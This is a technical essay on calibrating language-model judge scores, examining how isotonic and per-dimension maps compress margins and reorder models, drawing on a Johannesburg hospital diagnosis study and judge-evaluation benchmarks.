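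If each model has the larger share at some level, as A and B do, then one rising map puts A ahead and another puts B ahead. A map favours a model when its step is very large at a level where that model has the larger share and tiny everywhere else. A map fitted to a real calibration sample may or may not have steps like these.

Survey researchers have the same problem with questions such as "how satisfied are you with your life?", because nobody knows whether the steps between the answers are equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) uses a formula for regression coefficients that reduces to the margin identity when the regression only compares two groups. Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the analyses of 73 published papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 coefficients. For about 60% of the results, some relabelling of the scale that kept the answers in order could reverse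 the result. The figure was about 25% when they allowed only relabellings about as uneven as people's actual use of such scales.

Their measure of unevenness is the standard deviation of the steps divided by the largest standard deviation possible for a map with the same range. It is 0 for equal steps and 1 for a map that rises in a single jump. They also derive how uneven a map must be to eliminate a given lead. For A and B, an unevenness of only 0.06 is enough, and steps of 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 would tie the two models. For D and E, the required unevenness is 0.08. The example's isotonic map has an unevenness of 0.34.

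An evaluator can calculate the first kind of figure from the raw scores, before paying for any reference scores. If the figure is very low, the raw ranking depends on treating the judge's steps as equal, and the evaluator has little reason to expect equal steps in a fitted map.

Counting wins instead of averaging scores avoids the problem, because a win depends only on which output scored higher. B beats A in 55% of comparisons on either scale. But this win rate measures only how often B scores higher, and ignores how bad its other answers are. Medians have a similar advantage, as Kaiser and Lepinteur note, but on a five-point scale they leave many models tied.

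All of this assumes that the calibrated score depends only on the raw score. The two-stage method in *Causal Judge Evaluation* violates this assumption because it also uses answer length. With such a method, a model that writes long answers can rank below another model even if it has a larger share of raw scores above every threshold.

### Composite scores

The order of models can also change when an evaluator grades several dimensions, calibrates each one separately and then combines them. This can happen even when the calibration functions are linear, because each dimension may have a different slope.

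Suppose a composite score weights accuracy and safety equally. The calibration map for a raw score s is 0.9 + 0.8s for accuracy and 3.4 + 0.2s for safety.

| | Raw accuracy | Raw safety | Raw composite | Calibrated accuracy | Calibrated safety | Calibrated composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.50 | 3.30 | 4.20 | 3.75 |
| Model G | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.40 | 3.62 | 4.08 | 3.85 |

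F leads by 0.10 before calibration and trails by 0.10 after it. After calibration, a raw point of accuracy adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the composite, and a raw point of safety adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Calibration has therefore changed the relative weights on the judge's raw scores from 50:50 to 80:20, although the evaluator never changed the formula.

Using a separate map for each dimension can even reverse the order of two individual outputs. An output that scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for safety has a raw composite of 4.0, while one that scores 4 and 3 has a raw composite of 3.5. After calibration, their composites are 3.85 and 4.05. Calibration is guaranteed never to swap two outputs within a dimension, but that guarantee does not extend to the composite.

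The new weights may well be better. If the experts' safety scores rise by only 0.2 when the judge's rise by 1, then F's lead of 0.6 on the judge's scale predicts a lead of 0.12 on the experts'. The two dimensions still have equal weight in expert points. But the slope may be shallow either because the judge exaggerates differences in safety or because it detects them poorly, so that its noise flattens the map. In the second case, a much safer model gets only a slightly higher calibrated score, so a small calibrated gap does not prove that the models are about equally safe.

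In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, a companion paper to the hospital study, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) fitted twelve separate isotonic maps of this kind, one for each of three judges on each of four dimensions. They then recomputed the composites as weighted sums of the calibrated scores. One composite gives 30% each to the diagnosis, the clinical reasoning and patient safety, and 10% to the list of alternative diagnoses. The jury's rank correlation with the experts was 0.68 for the diagnosis but only 0.52 for safety. That difference alone would tend to make the safety maps shallower, though the slopes also depend on how widely the judges and the experts spread their scores.

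Calibration reweights judges in the same way. Once each judge has its own least-squares line, its influence on the average depends on how well its scores correlate with the experts' scores instead of how much of the scale it uses, so a judge that grades at random does not affect the comparison.

Fitting one map to the jury's average score keeps the raw weighting of the judges. Rouillard and colleagues also tried this and found no statistically significant difference in offset, root mean squared error, rank correlation or weighted kappa. Those measures concern single diagnoses, so closely matched models could still change places, as some did in Bassett and colleagues' main hospital results.

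An evaluator who wants to keep the raw ordering of composite scores can compute the composite first and then fit a single map from it to the experts' composite. This approach cannot separately correct a dimension that the judge exaggerates. It makes most sense when the calibration sample is too small to fit a separate map for each dimension.

### When separate maps improve a ranking

Separate calibration maps help when groups of scores are on different scales and scores have to be compared across groups, as with the pooled datasets in the Jury-on-Demand study.

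Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) give a much larger example from document search in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They compare *rerankers*, models that take the documents a search engine has found and sort them by relevance to the query. Here the judge grades documents, and each query gets its own map.

The judge scores ten documents at a time for the same query. The researchers keep only which document it preferred in each pair and fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that one document beats another depends on the difference between their hidden scores. Adding 10 to every score for a query would not change these probabilities, so a score of 2 on one query cannot be compared with a score of 2 on another.

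The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The easiest asks whether its topic is clearly related to the query, and the hardest whether it treats the topic in depth. Because the questions are the same for every query, they can link the scales. For each query the researchers fit a rising line,

calibrated score = τ × Bradley–Terry score + α, with τ above zero,

so that documents with equal calibrated scores have equal predicted chances of passing each question. On one of the test collections τ ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th. The same gap between two scores could thus mean about three times as much on one query as on another.

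To test the result, 46 annotators graded 2,268 documents for 292 queries without seeing any scores. Calibration raised the rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. Because calibrating with a rising line cannot change the order of documents within a query, the whole improvement came from comparisons between queries.

The judge's own yes-or-no answers set the common scale. The human grades were used only as a check, not to fit the lines. The annotators' questions were designed to resemble the judge's, which may have raised the correlation somewhat.

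Separate maps need a common standard like this. When Schmidt and colleagues instead gave every query's scores the same mean and standard deviation, the scores agreed less with the human grades than the uncalibrated scores did on all three collections. On the worst-affected collection, agreement fell from 0.641 to 0.515. Standardising treats every query as if its documents were equally good on average, which removes the differences the comparison is meant to find. In ordinary judge calibration, the reference scores provide the common standard.

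Calibration made scores more comparable between queries, but this had little effect on the comparison of models. In 289 comparisons of two rerankers on the same query, one reranker was better according to the annotators' grades. Using uncalibrated scores instead of calibrated ones reversed the metric's winner in only 7 of these. The metric compares the two rankings within a query, so raising or lowering all of that query's scores together matters little.

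Average scores behave similarly when two models answer the same questions. If each question has its own map a + bs, where s is the raw score, then a cancels from the margin between the models on that question and b multiplies the margin. Separate maps can still change the overall order by giving some questions more weight than others. The constants a affect the comparison when the models answer different questions, for example because one model fails to answer some questions.

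Annotators agreed with the metric more often when its margin was large. When two rerankers differed by at least 0.20 on its scale from 0 to 1, the annotators preferred the metric's winner in 96.8% of contests. When the difference was less than 0.02, they preferred its winner in 47.2%, no better than chance.

A higher correlation across pooled questions is weak evidence that a judge can choose between answers to the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts, because most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. Choosing the answer it scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

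Fitting a separate rising line for each prompt would not change any of those choices. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly did help. On 7,000 pairs, some of them deliberately easy, it raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% and cut the proportion of ties from 60% to 4%. Isotonic calibration of the original scores could not have broken any of those ties and might have created more.

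## A full example with ten models graded on hospital diagnoses

The hospital study by Bassett and colleagues reports both raw and calibrated averages for ten models, so it shows how isotonic calibration affects a real ranking. Calibration roughly halved the gaps between the models and changed the order only among those with nearly equal raw averages.

### How the study graded diagnoses

For the VALID study (Validation of LLMs versus Doctors in Diagnosis), researchers collected the records of 539 patients at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The records included scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes. For each of 300 of these cases, a panel of two senior specialists agreed on a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and the reasoning behind their choice. In late 2025, ten models diagnosed the same patients from the same records, once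 per case.

The panels had two jobs. Their diagnoses were the answer key for the judges, and they also graded the 330 diagnoses that became the calibration sample. Panels and judges graded on the same four dimensions, each from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the grades into two composites, S3 and S4:

| Dimension | What the grade measures | Weight in S3 | Weight in S4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Match with the panel's main and secondary diagnoses | 40% | 30% |
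| Alternatives | Match with the panel's list, with penalties for omissions and extras | 20% | 10% |
| Reasoning | Match with the panel's explanation | – | 30% |
| Safety | Safety of the patient if treatment followed this diagnosis | 40% | 30% |

The hospital's notes did not record the ward doctors' reasoning, so only S3 can compare the models with the doctors.

The jury consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 4.1 Opus. The judges did not see the patients' records or the names of the models. All three were also among the ten evaluated models, but Rouillard and colleagues found little sign of favouritism. On average, a judge graded its own company's models at most 0.041 points higher than other models, a difference just small enough to be due to chance. Even a real bias would mostly cancel out, because every model except Grok 4.1, whose company has no judge, comes from a company with exactly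 one judge on the jury.

The researchers fitted twelve isotonic maps, one for each judge on each dimension. They checked the maps with five-fold cross-validation, and the curves barely differed from fold to fold. Any two of those fits share three quarters of their training data, so some of the similarity comes from that overlap. The published scores come from maps refitted to the whole sample.

### What calibration did to single diagnoses

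The jury was stricter than the panels on every dimension, by 0.89 to 1.27 points. Calibration brought these offsets to zero, as isotonic regression always does on its own sample, and it reduced the errors:

| Jury compared with panels | Diagnosis | Alternatives | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, raw | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Root mean squared error, raw | 1.37 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
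| Root mean squared error, offset added | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Root mean squared error, isotonic | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Spearman correlation, raw | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Spearman correlation, isotonic | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Weighted kappa, raw | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, isotonic | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The third row, calculated from the first two, is the error that would remain after adding the offset to every score. This correction alone would have achieved most of the isotonic maps' improvement. On the diagnosis dimension, it would reduce the error from 1.37 to 1.04, while the isotonic maps reduce it to 1.00.

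The isotonic maps' extra improvement over the offset is probably real, because they reduce the squared error by roughly a further 3% to 14%, while a few additional parameters would gain only about 1% by chance in a sample of 330. The two corrections predict single diagnoses almost equally well, but the choice between them matters much more for comparing models, since the isotonic maps halve the margins between models and adding a constant leaves them unchanged.

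Calibration did not improve the ranking of single diagnoses. The jury's Spearman correlations fell by 0.01 to 0.02, and those of the individual judges by 0.04 to 0.08. Rouillard and colleagues count this as no change because no difference exceeds twice its combined standard error. But that test is insensitive when both sets of scores cover the same diagnoses, and all sixteen correlations fell, as ties would tend to make them do. The jury's correlations fell less than the individual judges', probably because a tie in one judge's calibrated scores disappears when the other two judges score the outputs differently.

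Subasic and colleagues likewise found no gain in ranking, even from methods that are free to reorder outputs.

Calibration raised the jury's weighted kappa on all four dimensions, significantly on all but safety. It lowered kappa for o3, the most lenient of the three judges, on three of the four dimensions, including from 0.54 to 0.46 on diagnosis. Calibration had a smaller offset to remove from o3's scores, so it could improve kappa less. Kappa also drops when calibrated scores vary much less than the panels' scores.

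### Raw and calibrated averages

These are the averages over all the cases that each model diagnosed, in order of raw S4:

| Evaluated model | S4 raw | S4 calibrated | S3 raw | S3 calibrated | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.41 | 4.04 | 3.35 | 4.01 | 288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.32 | 4.01 | 3.22 | 3.95 | 298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 3.98 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 300 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.27 | 3.97 | 3.17 | 3.93 | 197 |
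| GPT-5 Mini | 3.26 | 3.99 | 3.19 | 3.95 | 287 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.99 | 3.19 | 3.94 | 290 |
| Grok 4.1 | 3.01 | 3.85 | 2.93 | 3.80 | 288 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 3.83 | 2.92 | 3.80 | 300 |
| o4-mini | 2.92 | 3.80 | 2.88 | 3.77 | 291 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.92 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 3.76 | 195 |
| Ward doctors | – | – | 2.50 | 3.57 | 300 |

The range of S3, from GPT-5.1 down to the ward doctors, falls from 0.85 to 0.44. Among the models alone, it falls from 0.48 to 0.25. GPT-5.1's lead on S4 falls from 0.09 to 0.03. That looks like a drop of more than half, but the scores are rounded to two decimals, so the true drop could be only half, from 0.08 to 0.04.

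The large differences remain after calibration. The top six models lead the other four by at least 0.24 on raw S4 and at least 0.12 on calibrated S4, and all ten beat the ward doctors on both raw and calibrated S3. The researchers rewrote the study for a journal in August 2026 as *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), which gives a probability above 99.9% that every model beats the doctors on average.

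In the April version, Bassett and colleagues report that calibration reduces the difference between best and worst from 29% to 13%. These figures match a comparison of GPT-5.1's average S3 on all its cases with the ward doctors' average on only the 161 cases chosen for disagreement. That gap falls from 0.96 to 0.51. When both averages are taken on those 161 cases, the difference falls from 27% to 12%. Percentages exaggerate the change because calibration also raises the score that the gap is divided by. Adding one point to every score would reduce 29% to 22% without changing any gap.

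The compression affects the study's comparison of cost and performance. Bassett and colleagues emphasise that the models perform similarly although the most expensive costs 50 times as much per case as the cheapest, and they plot cost against calibrated scores. GPT-5 Mini, at about two cents a case, is 0.15 behind GPT-5.1 on raw S4 but only 0.05 behind on calibrated S4. A hospital deciding whether to pay for GPT-5.1 could reach a different decision depending on which scores it used.

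### Why the margins halved

Bassett and colleagues attribute the compression to the scale's upper limit. Calibration raises the scores, but none can go above 5, so high scores have less room to rise than low ones.

This ceiling probably explains only part of the shrinkage. Suppose a map added one point to every score from 1 to 4 and left 5 unchanged. The step from 4 to 5 would vanish, and the other three steps would stay the same. If the gap between two models came equally from all four steps, it would shrink by a quarter instead of a half.

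The moderate agreement between jury and panels probably explains much of the rest. When a judge and a panel often disagree, an isotonic map pulls the scores towards the overall mean, as it did in the worked example. The published scores look like this kind of shrinkage. Calibrated S3 rises by 0.51 per raw point between the ward doctors and the weakest model, and by 0.52 between the weakest model and the strongest. If the ceiling were the main cause, the second figure would probably be clearly lower.

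The cause affects which margins are closer to those the panels would have given. If the judges exaggerate the difference between good and bad diagnoses, the halved margins are the better estimate. But if the judges' grades are noisy, the halved margins may be too small. Averaging over 300 cases removes most of the noise from a model's raw average, but the map was fitted to single diagnoses, so it shrinks the margin between two averages as if all that noise were still there.

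### Which models changed places

All the reversals in the main results are on S4, among the models in third to sixth place. On raw scores, the order is Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini and o3, with 0.03 separating Gemini 2.5 Pro from o3. On calibrated scores, GPT-5 Mini and o3 tie at 3.99, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.98 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 3.97, so four of the six pairs switch order. On S3, calibration erases Gemini 3 Pro's 0.03 lead over GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1's 0.01 lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving both pairs tied.

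Calibration can reorder composite averages in several ways, and the grades on each dimension help to narrow them down:

| Raw average | Diagnosis | Alternatives | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 2.82 | 3.31 | 3.40 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.17 | 2.92 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats o3 on three dimensions and trails by only 0.01 on the fourth, reasoning, so putting more weight on reasoning could hardly have moved o3 ahead. The reversal more likely comes from uneven steps in the maps, or from the separate maps giving the three judges different influence. GPT-5 Mini, by contrast, leads Gemini 2.5 Pro on alternatives and reasoning and trails on diagnosis and safety, so a change in the effective weights alone could put it ahead.

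The models also did not all diagnose the same patients. The two Claude models accepted at most 100 images, which excluded them from about a third of the cases. Bassett and colleagues give separate results for the 195 cases that all ten models diagnosed. On these cases, GPT-5 Mini again overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro on S4 after calibration, but o3 does not. Calibration also turns o3's raw lead of 0.03 over GPT-5 Mini on S3 into a deficit of 0.02.

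The researchers give raw and calibrated scores for two more groups of cases, the 139 they picked largely at random and the 161 they picked for disagreement. In each group, calibration reverses the order of one pair of models on S3 and no pairs on S4. Across all four groups of cases, calibration never reversed a raw lead of more than 0.03.

The choice of cases changed some models' ranks more than calibration did. On raw S4, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second in the 139 cases but ties with o3 for fifth in the other 161, where it scores 0.10 below the second-place model.

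Even a small reversal can change a recommendation. Bassett and colleagues list four models that no cheaper model matches: Grok 4.1, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro would stay on this list under raw S4 but drop off under calibrated S4, because GPT-5 Mini is cheaper and its calibrated score is 0.01 higher.

### Agreement with the panels' ranking

We cannot tell from the tables above whether the raw or the calibrated order is closer to the panels' order. Rouillard and colleagues tested this on the diagnoses that the panels had graded. They ranked eight anonymised sources of diagnoses by average S3, once with the panels' scores and once with the jury's. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after.

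Eight sources form 28 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes the correlation by 2/28, or 0.07, which is more than the increase of 0.04. Without ties, three wrongly ordered pairs give a correlation of 0.79 and two give 0.86. No value in between is possible, so 0.78 and 0.82 must come from ties or some kind of averaging.

Under the chart of these rankings, Rouillard and colleagues give figures that favor the raw scores instead. Each judge's correlation with the panels was at least 0.86 before calibration and at least 0.79 after it. Every judge therefore had at most two pairs in the wrong order before calibration and at most three afterwards, which is again a difference of one pair.

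Some pairs have no clear right order, because three of the eight sources had nearly the same average panel grade and no source had more than 54 panel grades. The test is good evidence that the jury ranks models much as the panels do, but it is too coarse to show whether raw or calibrated scores rank them more reliably.

The judges agree more about which model comes first. All three ranked GPT-5.1 first and the ward doctors last, and the lowest Spearman correlation between any two judges' rankings was 0.89. On raw S3, GPT-5.1 also scored higher than each of the other models in at least 52% of the cases they shared. Its lead is narrow, but it appears in both the averages and the number of wins.

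### Why the low scores almost disappeared

A good average can hide a few dangerous diagnoses, so Bassett and colleagues also counted low scores. They used a threshold of 2 for raw scores and 2.5 for calibrated scores:

| Evaluated model | Raw score below 2 | Calibrated score below 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 (10%) | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28 (10%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29 (10%) | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 33 (11%) | 3 |
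| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22 (11%) | 0 |
| o3 | 33 (11%) | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 (15%) | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47 (16%) | 4 |
| o4-mini | 51 (18%) | 5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 35 (18%) | 4 |

The ten models together had 352 low scores out of 2,734 before calibration and 28 after it. For the ward doctors, the count fell from 65 out of 300 to 5. These counts are for the safety score according to the study's text, but for S3 according to its table caption.

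One reason for the drop is that the two thresholds are not equivalent. Bassett and colleagues acknowledge that 2.5 is stricter and compare it to about 1.5 on the raw scale, but it may be stricter than that. Calibration raised the ward doctors' average S3 from 2.50 to 3.57, and it raised lower averages by more than higher ones. If that trend continued to the bottom of the scale, a raw 2 would become about 3.3 and a raw 1 about 2.8, which is still above the threshold. The real maps must give somewhat lower scores than this, since 28 of the models' diagnoses still fell below 2.5.

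The other reason is that a calibrated score is an average. Suppose a judge gives 20 diagnoses a 1, and the panels give eight of them a 1, four a 2, four a 3 and four a 4. The panels' average is 2.2, so all 20 diagnoses get a calibrated score of 2.2. The panels gave 12 of the 20 a score of 2 or less, but an evaluator who applied that threshold to the calibrated scores would count none of them, and one who used a threshold of 2.5 would count all 20. Averaging the three judges makes low scores even rarer, because a diagnosis gets a low average only if all three grade it harshly.

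Neither column shows how many diagnoses the panels would have considered dangerous. The raw counts are probably too high, because the jury was 0.93 points stricter than the panels on safety. The calibrated counts are probably too low. The panels' safety scores typically differed from the calibrated ones by about 1.3 points, so a panel could easily have given a 2 to a diagnosis with a calibrated safety score of 3.5.

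A better estimate would come from fitting a separate map to whether the panel gave the diagnosis a safety score of 2 or less, as described earlier for pass rates. The 330 panel scores already show which diagnoses scored that low.

The calibrated counts are nearly useless for comparing models because they range only from 0 to 5. The raw rates at least separate the six stronger models, at 10% to 11%, from the four weaker ones, at 15% to 18%. The averages show the same split.

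## Checking that one map fits every model

How well the calibration map fits each model determines whether the halved margins in the hospital study or the original ones are closer to what the panels would have given. Residuals average zero over the whole calibration sample, but not necessarily for each model in it, let alone for a model outside it.

### The residual identity

By the definition of a residual, for any model A

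average reference score of A = average calibrated score of A + average residual of A.

The same holds for model B. Call the margin that experts would have produced by grading every output the true margin. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives

true margin − calibrated margin = average residual of A − average residual of B.

The calibrated margin is therefore right only if the two models have the same average residual, which need not be zero. If the map puts both models 0.3 points too low, both averages are wrong but the margin is right. An evaluator who wants to publish a model's average needs that model's average residual to be zero, a condition Landesberg and Narayan call *transport*.

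The same equation holds for raw scores, with offsets in place of residuals. The raw margin is therefore more accurate when the offsets differ less between the two models than the residuals do. Suppose experts grade some outputs from each model and find that the judge is 1.0 points too strict on A and 0.9 on B, while the average residuals are +0.15 and −0.10. The raw margin is off by 0.10 and the calibrated margin by 0.25, so the raw margin is better, even though the calibrated averages are much closer to the experts' scores.

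### Two judges with the same map

Suppose experts would give model A an average of 3.7 and model B an average of 3.3, a true margin of 0.4. The judge's raw score for each output is the expert score plus random noise that has nothing to do with the model or the quality of the output. Statisticians call this classical measurement error. If the noise has the same variance as the expert scores, the least-squares slope is

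variance of expert scores / (variance of expert scores + variance of noise) = 1/2.

If the calibration sample has equal numbers of outputs from A and B, the map is 3.5 + 0.5 × (s − 3.5), where s is the raw score. Isotonic regression would fit a step function close to this line.

This map is sensible for a single output, but model A's raw average over hundreds of outputs is already close to the correct 3.7. The map lowers that average to 3.6 and raises model B's from 3.3 to 3.4. The calibrated margin is therefore 0.2, half the true margin of 0.4, and grading more outputs does not correct the error.

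A judge may instead exaggerate the differences between outputs. Suppose experts give an output with raw score s an average score of 1.75 + 0.5s, whichever model wrote it. This is the same line as before, so the map is identical. If the models' raw averages are again 3.7 and 3.3, their expert averages are 3.6 and 3.4. The calibrated margin of 0.2 is therefore correct, while the raw margin of 0.4 is twice the correct size.

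| | True margin | Raw margin | Calibrated margin | Average residuals of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy judge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Exaggerating judge | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 and 0 |

The two calibration samples can have the same slope, correlation and held-out error when both models are pooled, and differ only in the experts' average score for each model.

With the noisy judge, the models at least stay in the right order, because the map is a straight line. With the exaggerating judge, raw scores can even put the models in the wrong order if the map is uneven, as it was for models D and E in the earlier example. Real judges are probably somewhere between the two.

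### Which judge the hospital jury resembles

Both judges would produce the halved range in the hospital study, so other evidence, such as repeated grading, is needed to tell them apart. Rouillard and colleagues had each judge grade the same three diagnoses 30 times. The standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores, averaged over the three diagnoses, ranged from 0.10 to 0.54 depending on the judge and the dimension. Averaging three judges would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.23 for the diagnosis score, which is far too little to halve a slope when the panels' own scores vary by more than a point. However, misreading a particular diagnosis the same way every time also counts as noise here, and regrading cannot reveal it.

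The panels' scores are noisy too. When a second panel regraded 30 of the diagnoses, its scores correlated with the first panel's at only 0.40 for the diagnosis and 0.29 for safety. The jury's scores correlated with the first panel's more strongly than that. Noise in the panels' scores lowers their correlation with the jury's but does not flatten the map, because the panels' errors tend to cancel when averaged at each raw score. If this noise causes most of the disagreement, the flat maps mean that the jury's scores exaggerate differences, and the halved margins are about right. The regrading is weak evidence, because the second panel did not see the patients' records and the sample was small. The 95% interval for the correlation on the diagnosis score runs from 0.07 to 0.67.

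The panels' averages for each model could show whether the jury is merely noisy or exaggerates the differences between models. If it is merely noisy, two models that differ by half a point on raw scores should also differ by about half a point on the panels' scores. If it exaggerates, they should differ by about a quarter of a point. Rouillard and colleagues chart the panels' averages for their eight anonymised sources next to the judges' averages, but do not tabulate the values. They note that the judges' averages move closer to the panels' after calibration, but this would happen under either explanation because calibration removes the offset.

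Even exact values would leave a lot of doubt, because the two explanations differ by only about 0.25 for models half a point apart. If residuals have a standard deviation of about one point and the panels have graded 50 outputs from each of two models, the difference between the models' average residuals has a standard error of about 0.2. Pooling all eight sources would help, as would grouping the grades by company, since the panels graded 139 diagnoses from OpenAI's models, 80 from Google's and 66 from Anthropic's.

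### Ranked models that the panels never graded

For several of the ranked models, there are no residuals to average. The panels graded diagnoses over the course of the study, and some of the final ten models came out too late to be included:

| Ranked model | Diagnoses graded by the panels |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 |
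| GPT-5 Mini | 3 |
| o3 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| o4-mini | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 41 |

Four of the ten ranked models, including the top one, are missing from the calibration sample. The other six supplied 169 of its 300 model diagnoses, and the rest came from models outside the ranking, such as GPT-5 (32) and GPT-4o Mini (23).

Rouillard and colleagues argue that this variety makes the calibration robust because it covers a wide range of quality. It does help the map cover the whole range of raw scores, but it cannot show that a GPT-5.1 diagnosis with a raw score of 4 is as good, on average, as an older model's diagnosis with the same score. Their cross-validation does not test this either if diagnoses from the same model appear in both the training and test folds. A better check would leave out one model at a time, fit the map on the others, and average the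 residuals for the model left out.

If the jury is noisy, the best models have positive residuals and the worst have negative ones, so calibration understates GPT-5.1's lead. A difference in style could instead make calibration overstate it, and a residual just 0.03 lower than its nearest rival's would erase GPT-5.1's calibrated lead on S4.

### Raw and calibrated rankings in a direct test

*Causal Judge Evaluation* is the most direct test of whether calibration improves a ranking of models. Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 opening questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and had five systems answer all of them:

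- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction (the base system)
- the same system with a different random seed
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- Llama 3.3 70B with an instruction to imagine parallel universes and choose the answer that most improves the user's life
- a system told to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, gave every answer a reference score. Both used the same prompt and a scale of 0 to 100, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers varied the number of questions from 500 to about 5,000 and the share of reference scores available for calibration from 5% to 100%, with 50 random draws for each combination. These are the averages over all combinations:

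| Scores used | Pairs of systems ordered correctly | Best system identified | Typical error in a system's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Isotonic | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
| Isotonic with answer length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

Isotonic calibration cut the error in the averages by almost three quarters but barely improved the ranking. The share of pairs ordered correctly rose by 0.9 percentage points. Five systems form ten pairs, so this means one more correct pair in about every eleven runs. Adding length to the calibration improved the ranking more but made the averages slightly less accurate.

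Even these small differences may come from a few pairs of systems with close scores. The error column leaves out the misleading system, but the ranking columns include it, and it is probably easy to rank last. The base system and its copy differ only by their random seed, so their order is nearly random. All the runs draw on the same questions and systems, so they are effectively one benchmark rather than 1,250 independent tests.

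Landesberg and Narayan emphasise that calibration with length ordered 99% of pairs correctly when it had all the questions and reference scores for 5% of them. This cost about $4, whereas GPT-5 would have cost $55. The 94% average is fairer to compare with the 90.9% for raw scores, since both cover the same mix of sample sizes. The reference scores come from GPT-5, which is also a language model, so the benchmark measures how well a cheap judge can reproduce GPT-5's ranking, which may differ from that of human experts.

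### Why answer length matters

Including length in the calibration map improves the ranking because residuals can differ between systems that write answers of different lengths. Suppose that among outputs with the same raw score, experts rate long answers 0.3 points lower than short ones, because the judge rewards length and the experts do not. If half the calibration sample is long, a map based on the raw score alone leaves average residuals of −0.15 for long answers and +0.15 for short ones. A model that writes long answers 80% of the time then has an average residual of −0.09, and one that does so 20% of the time has +0.09. The calibrated margin between them is therefore biased by 0.18 points in favour of the wordier model. A map that also uses length removes this error, but it cannot correct for unmeasured differences between models.

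### What the residual test caught

Landesberg and Narayan also fitted a map on the base system's answers and tested whether it works for the other four systems. For each system, the evaluator obtains reference scores for some of the answers, subtracts the calibrated scores from them, and uses a t-test to check whether the average residual differs from zero. Because they were testing four systems, they required a p-value below 0.0125 instead of 0.05.

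The copy, the larger model and the system with the unusual instruction passed the check. The misleading system failed, with an average residual of −0.31, or 31 points on the judge's 100-point scale. By the residual identity, the calibrated margin between the base system and the misleading one was about 0.31 too small. The error raised the misleading system's calibrated score, but not enough to move it out of last place.

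The test also found failures on MBPP, a set of short programming problems for which the reference is whether the code passes its tests. GPT-4o-mini judged code from five systems, one of which was GPT-4o-mini itself. Adding up the published figures shows how much of the real difference calibration lost:

| System | Share of code that passes | Average residual | Implied calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|
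| GPT-4o, standard prompt (used to fit the map) | 87.4% | 0 | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | 87.4% |
| System told to write faulty code | 56.0% | −0.280 | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's real lead of 6.5 percentage points over GPT-4o-mini disappears, and its lead over the faulty system falls from 31 points to about 3. Landesberg and Narayan blame the first failure on GPT-4o-mini judging its own work, and warn against letting a model judge itself without a residual test. But shrinkage could explain both failures. They report that judging was only slightly better than guessing on this task. Fitting a map to such weak judging makes it nearly flat, so every system gets roughly the average of the system used to fit the map. Any weaker system then has a negative residual, whichever model is the judge.

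The two systems that passed don't prove that the map is good either. Both were GPT-4o with different prompts, and their pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4% were almost the same as the base system's, so a map that gave every piece of code a score of 0.874 would also have passed.

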